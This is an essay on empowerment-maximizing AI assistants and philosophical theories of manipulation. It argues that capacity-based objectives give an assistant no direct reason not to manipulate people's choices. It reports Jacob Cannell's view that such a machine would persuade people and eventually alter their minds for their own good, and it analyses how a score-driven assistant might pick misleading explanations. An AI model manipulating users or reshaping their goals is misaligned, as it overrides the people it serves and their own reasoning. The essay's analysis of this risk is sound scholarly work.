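# Would an AI assistant that maximizes human empowerment have any reason not to manipulate people's choices?

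## What does an assistant that maximizes empowerment try to increase?

In AI research, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as an account of what animals and robots might pursue when they have no particular task. Over the next two decades, other groups used it to design AI assistants that try to increase the empowerment of the person they serve. Such an assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. It removes obstacles and provides tools, and the person chooses the goal.

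Empowerment belongs to a class of capacity-based objectives, which score an assistant by how much a person could bring about, whether or not the person gets what they want. These objectives appeal to people who worry that a machine will guess human wishes wrongly and act on that guess. But an assistant that talks with people can affect how they choose as well as what they are able to do. Whether it would have any reason not to manipulate their choices depends on the exact quantity it maximizes, and researchers have used the word "empowerment" for several.

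### Four doors

The definitions share a few terms. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where a person is standing and which doors are unlocked. An *action* is anything an agent can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. People have policies too. Someone who takes the stairs on nine days out of ten, and the lift on the other, has a policy that gives the stairs a probability of 0.9 and the lift 0.1. The environment determines how likely each later state is after the agent acts.

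Mutual information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It measures how much knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For an action A and a later state S,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the entropy of the later state, or how uncertain it is to someone who doesn't know the action. H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does know the action. If every action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

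Suppose a person is in a corridor with four doors, each leading reliably to its own room. If the person picks a door at random with equal chances, an onlooker who missed the pick has 2 bits of uncertainty about the room and one who saw it has none, so the mutual information between door and room is 2 bits. It falls to 1.75 bits if the person takes the first door half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and each of the other two an eighth of the time. It is zero if the person always takes the third door, because an onlooker who knows the habit learns nothing from watching.

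Zero is an odd score for that last person, who has the same four doors as everybody else. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, avoided the oddity in 2005 by taking a maximum:

Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a communication line, with the agent's action as the input signal and the later state as the output. Empowerment is the line's channel capacity, which is the most information it could carry if used in the best possible way. With four reliable doors, the best use is to spread the choices evenly, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits for both the random chooser and the creature of habit. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information depends on both the sender's choices and the line, whereas capacity depends only on the line, so the person's policy doesn't affect their empowerment.

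Empowerment depends a good deal on how reliable the doors are. Suppose each door leads to its own room with probability 0.7 and to each of the other three rooms with probability 0.1. By symmetry, an even spread is still best, and H(S) is still 2 bits. But someone who knows the door remains unsure of the room, by −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits, so empowerment falls to about 0.64 bits. It falls less, to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 bits, if each door opens properly with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the person in the corridor. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but only in the second can someone tell from the outcome alone whether the door failed.

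In the full definition the agent commits to a sequence of n actions, and the channel runs from that sequence to the situation n steps later. In the 2005 papers the channel also ends at the agent's own sensor, so that only influence the agent can perceive counts. Most of the work on assistants ends it at the state of the world instead. (With a sensor at the far end, an agent can score well by standing in front of a mirror.)

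When each action has only one possible result, empowerment can be calculated by counting the outcomes an agent can reach. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, works out the case of an agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. A fixed box lowers the figure for a nearby agent, to as little as 5.86 bits, because it blocks some routes. A box that the agent can push, and whose position it can sense, raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits, because every place the box might end up counts as a further outcome. A dead agent has zero empowerment because it can't affect anything. Klyubin and colleagues stress that empowerment measures what an agent could do, which generally differs from what it does, and that it takes no account of what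 any action or state means.

### Turning the measure on somebody else

The early work on empowerment was about agents that look after themselves, not agents that help others. In their survey of that work, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people, if asked, would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They take this as a sign that organisms value being prepared, and they propose empowerment as a measure of preparedness, which stands in for the chance of surviving and reproducing.

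Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, extended the measure to a robot's human partner. They wanted a general guide to what a robot should do before anyone gives it a goal, one that didn't require it to understand human language or conventions. They describe this aim as similar to that of the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The guide combines three quantities. Maximizing its own empowerment gives the robot a reason to keep itself working. Maximizing the human partner's empowerment gives it a reason to protect that person, since someone injured or trapped can bring about less. The third quantity measures how much the person's actions can influence the robot, and maximizing it keeps the robot responsive. Each quantity measures a capacity, so those that concern the person's actions are calculated as a maximum over everything the person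 might do, regardless of what the person usually does.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their assistant's reward in each state is

R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment in that state)

where R_original covers general matters such as not crashing into things and c sets how much weight the person's empowerment gets. The second term is the 2005 capacity, ending at the world state. It contains a spread of possible action sequences, but that spread exists only for the calculation and, as Du and colleagues note, never generates anyone's behaviour. The person's real policy comes in elsewhere. The assistant doesn't know it, so the model folds the person's moves into the workings of the environment, and from the assistant's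 side the person is part of the weather. What the person tends to do therefore affects which situations come up, and so what the assistant learns, but not how many points a given situation is worth.

Capacity takes a lot of computation when states and actions are continuous, so Du and colleagues used a substitute in their study with real users. Their program simulates many action sequences from the current state, records where each one ends, and takes the variance of the end points. This requires little computation, but it measures something different from capacity. Two reachable rooms at opposite ends of a building give a larger variance than four side by side, even though the capacity is 1 bit for the two rooms and 2 bits for the four. Du and colleagues say that the substitute assumes even noise and a strong signal, and they leave a rigorous study of it to later work.

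### Why not find out what the person wants?

The usual alternative to maximizing empowerment is to infer the person's goal from their behavior and help them achieve it. Du and colleagues show how this can fail, using the example of a robot that controls four doors and a person who wants to go through door C. If the robot wrongly infers that the person wants door B, it opens only B, which doesn't help. A robot that maximizes empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person wouldn't fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

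An assistant can infer the wrong goal because people make mistakes, which makes their actions poor evidence of their aims, or because the real goal is not on the list it is considering. In one of the simulations by Du and colleagues, a goal-inferring assistant sometimes pushed a heavy block onto the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and neither made progress before time ran out. Du and colleagues accept that inference is the better method when the list of goals is short and correct. But they worry that even an assistant that infers the goal perfectly may simply carry the person there, rather than moving the obstacles and letting the person act.

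Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) add in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that people may not know their own goals, or may change them, and that an assistant that works hard at a slightly wrong goal can do real harm. They compare their proposed assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome.

The argument for increasing empowerment is that capacity is useful for almost any goal. For example, a person with four working doors is more likely to be able to reach the room they want than a person with two. Measures of goal-based power make this assumption explicit by adding up how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. The assumption fails when the goal itself reduces a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices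 of where to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant to obstruct that decision to preserve the family's options, and the researchers list this as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment.

### Counting only the choices people make

The capacity of a corridor goes up when somebody adds a fifth door, from 2 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32, even if the person will never use it. Myers and colleagues wanted an assistant that helps people reach the states they are trying to reach, and they also had a practical problem, because a learning system sees only how people do behave and not the best way they could. Their solution was to drop the maximum. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states under the policies that the person and the assistant are following:

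Effective empowerment = the expected sum, over times t, of γᵗ × I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

In this formula, aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state at that time, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be. At γ = 0.9, a value from the paper's experiments, the typical look-ahead is about ten steps. Summing over time gives the assistant a reason to act now so that the person's choices will have more effect later. In practice, the assistant's reward is a neural network's estimate of how much better it can predict the future when given the person's action than when not.

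The score now depends on the person's policy, which sets the spread of actions at each step and helps determine what happens afterwards. In the corridor, the unused fifth door adds nothing to the score. The person who takes the first door half the time scores 1.75 bits, and the one who always takes the third door scores zero no matter what the assistant does to the other doors.

### Does a high score mean the person is better off?

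Myers and colleagues proved a theorem on this point, the first of its kind as far as they know. Suppose the person has a reward function, a number attached to each state that says how much they value it, and suppose the assistant can't see it. The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the long-run reward they can expect from it). Better actions are likelier, and mistakes happen. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at a very high β they almost never err. Write E for effective empowerment and J for the reward the person collects, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. Then for γ close enough to 1, which is to say for a long enough horizon,

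√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is the constant 2.718…. Turned around, J is at least (e/β)√E. A person with β = e and an effective empowerment of 0.25 must be getting an average reward of at least 0.5.

The inequality gives a lower bound on J. An assistant that raises E raises this bound, but J may have been well above it already, and the inequality allows J to fall while the bound rises. For a given score, the bound is also lower when β is larger, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who choose best.

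The argument also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the possible reward functions are uniformly distributed, so that every state is equally likely to be the one the person values. Myers and colleagues say that any other distribution would in general require a correction term. The argument also assumes that every state can eventually be reached, which fits a video game kitchen better than a person's life, where some steps can't be undone.

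The proof has two steps. The first shows that where the person ends up in the very distant future depends on their policy, which depends on what they want, and no longer on any single action. Today's action therefore carries information about the distant future only through what it reveals about the person's reward function, so it can't carry more information about that future than about the reward function. The second step shows that actions can reveal much about the reward function only if the person gets a lot of reward by choosing them, which yields the factor β/e.

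In that limit, the goal produces both the action and the far-off state, and the action doesn't cause the state. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that mutual information is symmetric and doesn't measure causation, while capacity does because it assumes full control over the action. Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum that defines capacity, so their score reflects real behaviour but isn't guaranteed to measure influence.

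The theorem also treats the reward function as fixed from outside. The assistant can change what the person is able to do, and so which actions are rewarded, but not what the person wants. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an assistant that could talk someone into a different goal.

### Finishing the obvious sentence

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to large language models that help people write code. The state is the program text so far. The assistant suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then types more. The paper argues that anyone could predict the next line of boilerplate, so typing it gives programmers little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

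Training cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant is trained to produce the longest stretch of that text whose negative log probability stays below a chosen threshold. Ellis and colleagues connect this to effective empowerment with γ set to 0, so that only the programmer's next move counts. The mutual information between the next piece of text and the future text can't exceed the entropy of the next piece, and the negative log probability of that piece under the language model is a rough estimate of its entropy.

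The bound implies that predictable text must be low in empowerment, so a person loses little when the assistant writes it. Unpredictable text can be low in empowerment too. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable can be hard to guess and make no difference to anything.

In theory, this method uses the programmer's policy, as effective empowerment requires. In the training runs, a language model estimated that policy, and another language model, Google's Gemma 3, wrote the 4,138 "human" solutions used as the text. The rule maximizes the length of a suggestion, under a cap on how surprising it is. Because the text was already written, the assistant never acts on anyone during training and can't learn how its suggestions affect a programmer's later choices. The assistants of Du and colleagues and of Myers and colleagues do learn from the consequences of their actions.

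### "Almost all we need"

These papers propose empowerment as a useful training signal. Jacob Cannell goes further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that it solves most of the problem of building safe, very capable AI, because such a system only needs to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of their values. His premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly every final goal gives an agent reason to gather the same means, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence. The further ahead one plans, the more similar the good plans for different goals become, so a long-range planner that works to increase a person's power is also working for whatever that person turns out to want. Cannell also challenges sceptics by arguing that a machine that seeks power for others needs nearly the same machinery as one that seeks power for itself, and that the two differ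 in whose empowerment they compute. Most technical reasons why the first couldn't work are therefore also reasons not to fear the second.

Empowerment doesn't capture the value of pleasure. Spending a hundred dollars on a good dinner uses up a hundred dollars' worth of options, so a pure empowerment maximizer would always skip the dinner. Cannell answers that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want, and that the short-term part is much easier to model separately. This doesn't concede enough, because people want fun, company and relief from pain for their own sake over a whole life as much as over an evening.

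Cannell also thinks such a machine would, to some extent, try to change people's minds. He expects that persuasion would at first be an easy way to move people towards choices that leave them with more power. Later, if human minds became what limited human power, the machine would seek to alter some aspects of them. He thinks these changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, because more power serves nearly any goal. By this reasoning, changing what somebody wants is harmless so long as their power grows, however the machine does it.

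## What makes an influence on someone's choice manipulative?

Unlike Cannell, philosophers who write about manipulation care a good deal about how someone comes to change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which surveys their work up to early 2026, finds few if any who hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person. In one of its examples, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers. The student ends up able to do more, so there is no problem by Cannell's standard, but many people would still think the teacher should have looked for an honest way to persuade the student.

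Steering is any influence that changes what a person chooses, such as good advice, a sale sign or a threat. Manipulation is steering that treats the person's reasoning in the wrong way, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation begins with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya to do something and won't use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate, nag, threaten to sulk, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgment. People call all of these tactics manipulation, as distinct from rational persuasion and coercion. But it isn't obvious what nagging and exaggeration have in common, and each of the main definitions fits some of these tactics better than others.

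### Going around a person's reason

According to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), perhaps the most popular idea is that manipulation bypasses, or at least subverts, a person's reason. Subliminal advertising, as popularly pictured, is an example of bypassing. A message to drink Coke flashes up too briefly for anyone to notice, and a viewer buys one without having weighed the decision.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes two purer examples from debates about free will. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black, whose equipment can control Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses. Alfred Mele imagined Beth, an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists who find out what motivates her, instil the outlook of a keen and productive scholar, and remove whatever values were holding her back. Black's control would stop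 Jones's actions from depending on what he wants, whereas the dean changes what Beth wants and leaves her able to act on it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, because it rewrites all or most of a person's mental states, usually by extraordinary means. People tend to think that the victim isn't free, and some philosophers argue that nobody in a deterministic universe would be free either. Everyday manipulation influences a particular choice by familiar means, in someone whose mind is otherwise their own. Few philosophers have explored how the two are related. An assistant that chats with people has only the everyday means, though it could use them daily for years. The machine that Cannell expects to alter some aspects of human minds would be more like Beth's dean.

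Everyday manipulation rarely bypasses reason entirely. All of Irving's tactics leave Tonya to think and decide for herself. Some philosophers therefore require only that the influence escape conscious reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially influential, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers gaslighting, in which someone makes another person doubt their own judgment, and many of the mental shortcuts that advertisers exploit. It doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in. The parent can see both the influence and its purpose, so the definition would still exclude this case if it required only the manipulator's intention to be hidden.

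Loosening the definition to count any non-rational influence as manipulation makes it far too broad. It would then include Cohen's examples of a smile for the clerk at a counter, smart clothes at a job interview and a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder. It would also include nearly everything anyone says aloud, because speech is full of non-rational influence. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark, and listeners work out which from the speaker's manner, which isn't an argument.

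### Interfering with reasons

A manipulator may instead engage the person's reasoning but distort it. In one of Gorin's cases, Dr Rasmussin has a ninety-year-old patient who probably has less than six months to live and insists on an expensive treatment for a lesser ailment. He has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want her to resent him. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she turns it down. What he said was true, and she thought about it, but her decision depended on the wording rather than on anything relevant to her aim, which was to extend her life by any means available.

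Several definitions of manipulation fit this case. Jason Hanna, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that manipulation uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo defines it as deliberately interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. He thinks manipulators depend on the target's ability to reason and turn it against the target.

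This depends on which reasons count. The patient's own values gave her good reason to want the treatment. But Rasmussin thinks a younger or healthier patient would benefit more, and if that is a reason for her too, his wording may have brought her closer to what she had most reason to do.

Gorin makes the difficulty worse with the case of Jacques, who is convinced that without God his life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned well by his own standards. One could reply that he had no good reason to kill himself and that James exploited his mistake. So Gorin offers another case, in which the person being influenced makes no mistake. A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months'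 time. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice and true information until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She had good reason to believe everything he said, yet if she later read about the plan in his journal, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her.

If Gorin is right, a person can manipulate with nothing but good arguments, and it matters why they offer them. His own definition, which Cohen quotes, requires deliberate, non-coercive influence and any one of four further conditions:

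1. The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do the thing.
2. The influencer believes that the target has sufficient reason but isn't motivated by it.
3. The influencer is motivated by that reason but deliberately leads the target to act on a different one.
4. The influencer uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as a powerful default setting.

Cohen objects that the fourth condition counts the pat on the shoulder as manipulative. He also describes David, who truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks David does not manipulate Dina if she asked him whether to go, but does if he seeks her out knowing that she is interested in him. David's advice and ulterior motive are the same in both versions, and nothing in Gorin's definition concerns who started the conversation.

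### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers in a person's mind, each with an ideal setting. In Noggle's view, someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person's levers away from these ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it.

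Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the standard example of a manipulator. He leads Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful, mostly by insinuation, and stirs up a jealousy that the facts don't warrant. Sulking can also be manipulative. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it's Gretel's turn. He needn't tell her anything she doesn't know, but he is trying to get her to give his preference more weight than he thinks it deserves.

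This account handles emotional appeals better than the idea of bypassing does. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight, is trying to move a lever towards its ideal. Noggle calls this counselling. He defines the ideal by the influencer's own beliefs, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. So a racist who tries to stir up fear of other races, sincerely believing that the fear is warranted, isn't manipulating anybody. Noggle accepts this, and adds that what the racist does may be worse than manipulation.

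The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some variants. Hanna prefers an objective standard for what counts as faulty. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty state is typically, or probably in the circumstances, against the person's interests. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

Peer pressure is a problem for all of these. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Taylor, who needs a cheap place to stay in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking, but he feels he must join in to keep his room. His housemates needn't deceive him, and his worry about losing the room may be reasonable.

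Taylor's case suggests that manipulation is a kind of pressure, weaker than coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faden, Beauchamp and King gave one of the earliest versions of this account in 1986. Their example is a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is his best option but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with a person's options and manipulation with how they decide, but this patient doesn't clearly fit either description. Not all manipulation is pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure don't claim otherwise. Marcia Baron, for instance, treats pressure and trickery as separate forms of manipulation.

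Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why a single word covers both. In his 2025 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, Noggle tries to explain this by arguing that all manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while in pressure it is a weak-willed choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own judgment of what would be best (akrasia). The parent who buys the phone, for example, still thinks it's a bad idea but can't stand any more nagging.

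This works well for the phone case but less well for Taylor's. If rents are high enough, he may judge it best, all things considered, to drink with the others, and then he hasn't made a mistake. Noggle could reply that the housemates are bargaining hard, not manipulating him. But peer pressure is an ordinary example that a theory of manipulative pressure ought to explain.

### Not caring whether the reasons get across

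Klenk argues that the fault lies in the manipulator, who is careless about whether the influence reveals reasons to the target. An influence reveals reasons if it makes the person more likely to do what the reasons support, and to do it because they recognize those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument can. Klenk's test is whether the influencer would still have used the method if it hadn't revealed any reasons. A manipulator would have, so long as it worked, while someone who wants to persuade would have chosen another method. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, in Frankfurt's technical sense of talk by someone who doesn't care whether it's true.

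Taylor's housemates fail this test. So does a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins an election with good arguments for protecting it, if she would have used bad arguments had they worked better. Klenk also applies the test to a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. It's hard to call him manipulative on Noggle's 1996 account, because he wants the pupils to eat well and isn't trying to put anything faulty into their heads. Klenk counts him as manipulative just because he chose the arrangement for its effectiveness, regardless of whether it helps the pupils see why they should eat the healthy food.

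Klenk's formal definition adds a second condition, that the method actually reveals reasons, and influence that fails either condition is manipulation. Taken literally, this means a conscientious teacher whose explanation only confuses the class is a manipulator. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) restates the account without the second condition, which the idea of carelessness doesn't seem to need.

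Even so, the account is very broad. Klenk accepts that parents may often manipulate small children and that lovers can manipulate each other without doing anything wrong. He thinks manipulating children becomes less acceptable as they get older and better able to respond to reasons. Anyone who adopts his definition therefore needs a further argument to show that a particular act of manipulation is bad.

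### Six cases

The accounts are easier to compare on a common set of cases, with the details filled in:

- **A lie about a price.** A salesman says that a bicycle costs twice as much everywhere else, knowing that it doesn't.
- **A guilt trip.** A mother tells her grown son, who has to work at Christmas, how lonely she will be. She wants him to feel guiltier than she thinks he should, and he knows what she is doing.
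- **A default setting.** An employer puts staff into a pension scheme unless they tick a box, because few people bother to tick boxes. The form explains this plainly.
- **A graphic health warning.** A ministry puts a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets to bring home a real danger.
- **Flattery.** An employee praises her boss's speech so that he will like her. The speech was good, but she would have praised a bad one.
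- **A selective briefing.** An official gives a minister only true facts, and only those that favour the option he prefers.

| Case | Hidden influence | Interference with reasons | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a price | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guilt trip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Default setting | Perhaps: the form is plain, but people may not notice the default's pull | Yes for Gorin; for Hanna, only if it makes deliberation worse | No, if the employer thinks staff should join | No | Yes |
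| Graphic health warning | No | Arguably yes for Gorin; no for Hanna if it improves deliberation | No | No | No |
| Flattery | Yes, unless the boss sees through it | Yes for Gorin, because of her motive | Only if she thinks his warmth would be misplaced | No | Yes |
| Selective briefing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Pressure accounts for only one case in six. The lie and the selective briefing get the same answer to every question, although everything in the briefing is true. Noggle gives the similar example of charities that collect for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries. Every answer leaves something out, so omission is a concern for anything that answers questions.

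Some defenders of nudges, which are small, deliberate changes to how a choice is presented, argue that deliberate framing can't be manipulative because every choice has to be framed somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an analogy to show that deliberate framing can still be manipulative even if some framing is unavoidable. A passenger on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

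Small changes to the stories alter some of the answers. If the ministry chose the photograph only because it cut sales, and would have used an irrelevant but disgusting picture if that had worked better, Klenk would have to call the warning manipulative. If the mother sincerely believes that her son owes her Christmas, her guilt trip isn't trickery in Noggle's sense.

Cohen suspects that no definition will capture manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory places cases on a scale by how closely they resemble operating a person like a mechanism. Features such as secrecy and the use of someone's weaknesses move a case up the scale, but no single feature decides whether it is manipulation. That may well be how people use the word, but it is less help to someone who has to write a rule for a machine.

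### Can software manipulate anyone?

Many of the answers in the table depend on what the influencer believes or wants. Noggle requires an intention to lead the other person astray, partly because there is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. They can be sure of their own view of what would be ideal for the other person.

Other philosophers require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Baron thinks it's enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how, even if they aren't aware of that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, but not consciously. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention has to say that Joan isn't being manipulative, which is hard to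 believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a hypothetical program that tries out different content, layouts and notifications on a website and keeps whichever make people more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate. The program could easily settle on methods that people would call manipulative if a human had picked them. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can deny that this is manipulation, while others can say that it is. One compromise is to say that the program manipulates only in a looser sense. Another possibility is to blame the designers and say the program is manipulative because they didn't take enough care to keep it from using such methods, even if they never meant it to be.

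Klenk starts with the person being influenced and asks what makes their behaviour manipulated, whoever or whatever caused it. He answers that an injustice must explain the behaviour in the right way. For example, Iago wrongs Othello, and that wrong explains Othello's beliefs. Klenk then imagines that Iago is a machine, and what has happened to Othello seems the same. By this reasoning, a recommender system, which selects what people see in a feed, could manipulate someone into believing that an election was rigged, even though it has no intentions.

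The example of the machine Iago is persuasive, but the definition is too broad. Klenk applies it to road underpasses so low that some people can't get to a public beach, and he concludes that the city's architecture manipulates them. These people have suffered an injustice, and it explains why they aren't at the beach. But it hasn't affected their reasoning, because they know where they want to go and can't get there. The definition is also impossible to use without first deciding what people are entitled to.

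Klenk's test of carelessness is more useful for an assistant that learns to maximize a score, because it concerns how the assistant selects its methods, which researchers can study without deciding whether a machine has intentions. The reward that Du and colleagues gave their assistant has no term for whether an influence reveals reasons to the person. Their assistant didn't talk, but one that did and learned from the same reward would choose between a clear explanation and a misleading one according to which scored higher. Klenk once argued that technology is bound to be manipulative because it can't care about people's reasons. He is no longer sure, and thinks this inability might instead mean that the concept of manipulation doesn't apply to machines at all. Anyone who traces the fault to the designers, who chose the score, can leave that question open.

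## Can a person be manipulated without losing any options?

Joseph Raz thought a person can be manipulated without losing any options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (page 377, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), he contrasts manipulation with coercion, which takes options away. A manipulator leaves the options as they are and distorts how someone makes decisions, what they prefer or which goals they adopt. For example, a mugger removes the option of keeping both one's wallet and one's health, while a con artist leaves the victim free to keep the wallet but influences the decision to hand it over.

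If Raz is right, an assistant could protect every option a person has and still manipulate them. The standard mathematical definition of empowerment implies something close to his claim for an assistant that maximizes it.

### Two bits either way

Write P(s | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and p(a) for the probability that the person takes action a. Written out in full, the mutual information between action and outcome is

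I(A; S) = the sum, over all actions and outcomes, of p(a) × P(s | a) × log₂ [P(s | a) / P(s)]

where P(s), the overall chance of outcome s, is the sum of p(a) × P(s | a) over all actions. So the formula has two ingredients, the person's choices and the consequences of each action. Empowerment is the largest value the formula can take when p ranges over every possible way of choosing. The person's real way of choosing is one candidate among all the others. If somebody changes it, the set of candidates stays the same, and so does the largest value. An influence that alters p and leaves every P(s | a) alone therefore can't change empowerment at all, however many actions there are and however unreliable they may be.

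Suppose the person in the corridor with four reliable doors has been choosing evenly among them until an assistant persuades them to favour door 3. They now take it 99 per cent of the time and divide the remaining 1 per cent equally among the other doors. The information their actual choices carry falls from 2 bits to about 0.10 bits. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, because they could spread their choices evenly again.

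As long as each door still leads to the same room, the person's empowerment score is the same however the assistant got them to go through door 3. It might have told them truthfully that room 3 has the only window. It might have changed their goal by giving them a taste for whatever is in room 3, or broken the link between their goal and their action by repeating "door 3" until they went there regardless of what they wanted.

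### The argument, and what "direct" means

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A capacity-based objective scores a person's situation only by what the available actions would bring about.
2. Some manipulation changes only which of those actions the person takes.
3. So the objective gives an assistant no direct reason against that manipulation.

The word "direct" is needed because a person's choice can affect their later empowerment. If room 3 has no way out, the person's empowerment drops once they are inside, and an assistant that collects its reward over time will receive less for having sent them there. This gives the assistant an indirect reason not to steer them into room 3, but the same reason applies equally to honestly advising them to enter it.

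Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, retells a case of Gorin's in which two colleagues want the same promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of what he is doing. She relapses, her work suffers and he gets the job. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would have a reason not to treat her like this, because the relapse costs her many of her options. But that reason concerns only the damage, so it would not count against an equally shameless campaign to get her to take evening classes in accounting, and it might even count in favour of one.

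### Testing the first premise

The first premise holds for channel capacity. It also holds for the substitute that Du and colleagues used with real people, because their program simulates its own action sequences and ignores which ones the person tends to choose. It holds for the human partner's capacity to influence Salge and Polani's robot too, because a robot that obeys every order scores just as high on that measure if it talked the person into giving the orders.

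Effective empowerment is an exception, because it depends on the choices people actually make. In the corridor it would fall from 2 bits to 0.10. But it would fall by the same amount if the person had switched to door 3 after hearing a frank and accurate description of the four rooms. Effective empowerment falls when someone's choices become more predictable, whether they were manipulated or learned something.

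The original 2005 version of empowerment is a partial exception, because its channel ends at the agent's own sensor. Suppose the person wears a headset, and the assistant shows them the same grey room whichever door they take. Their empowerment is 2 bits when measured at the state of the world, but zero when measured at their eyes. The sensor version therefore gives the assistant a direct reason not to hide the results of people's actions from them. It gives no such reason not to lie beforehand about which door to take, since the person will still see the room they enter.

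### Testing the second premise

Klenk takes an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear, knowing how guilty she will feel, and she cancels. Her ticket was valid, and her parents would have worried just as much if Mike had kept quiet, so he made her less willing to go without changing what would happen if she went.

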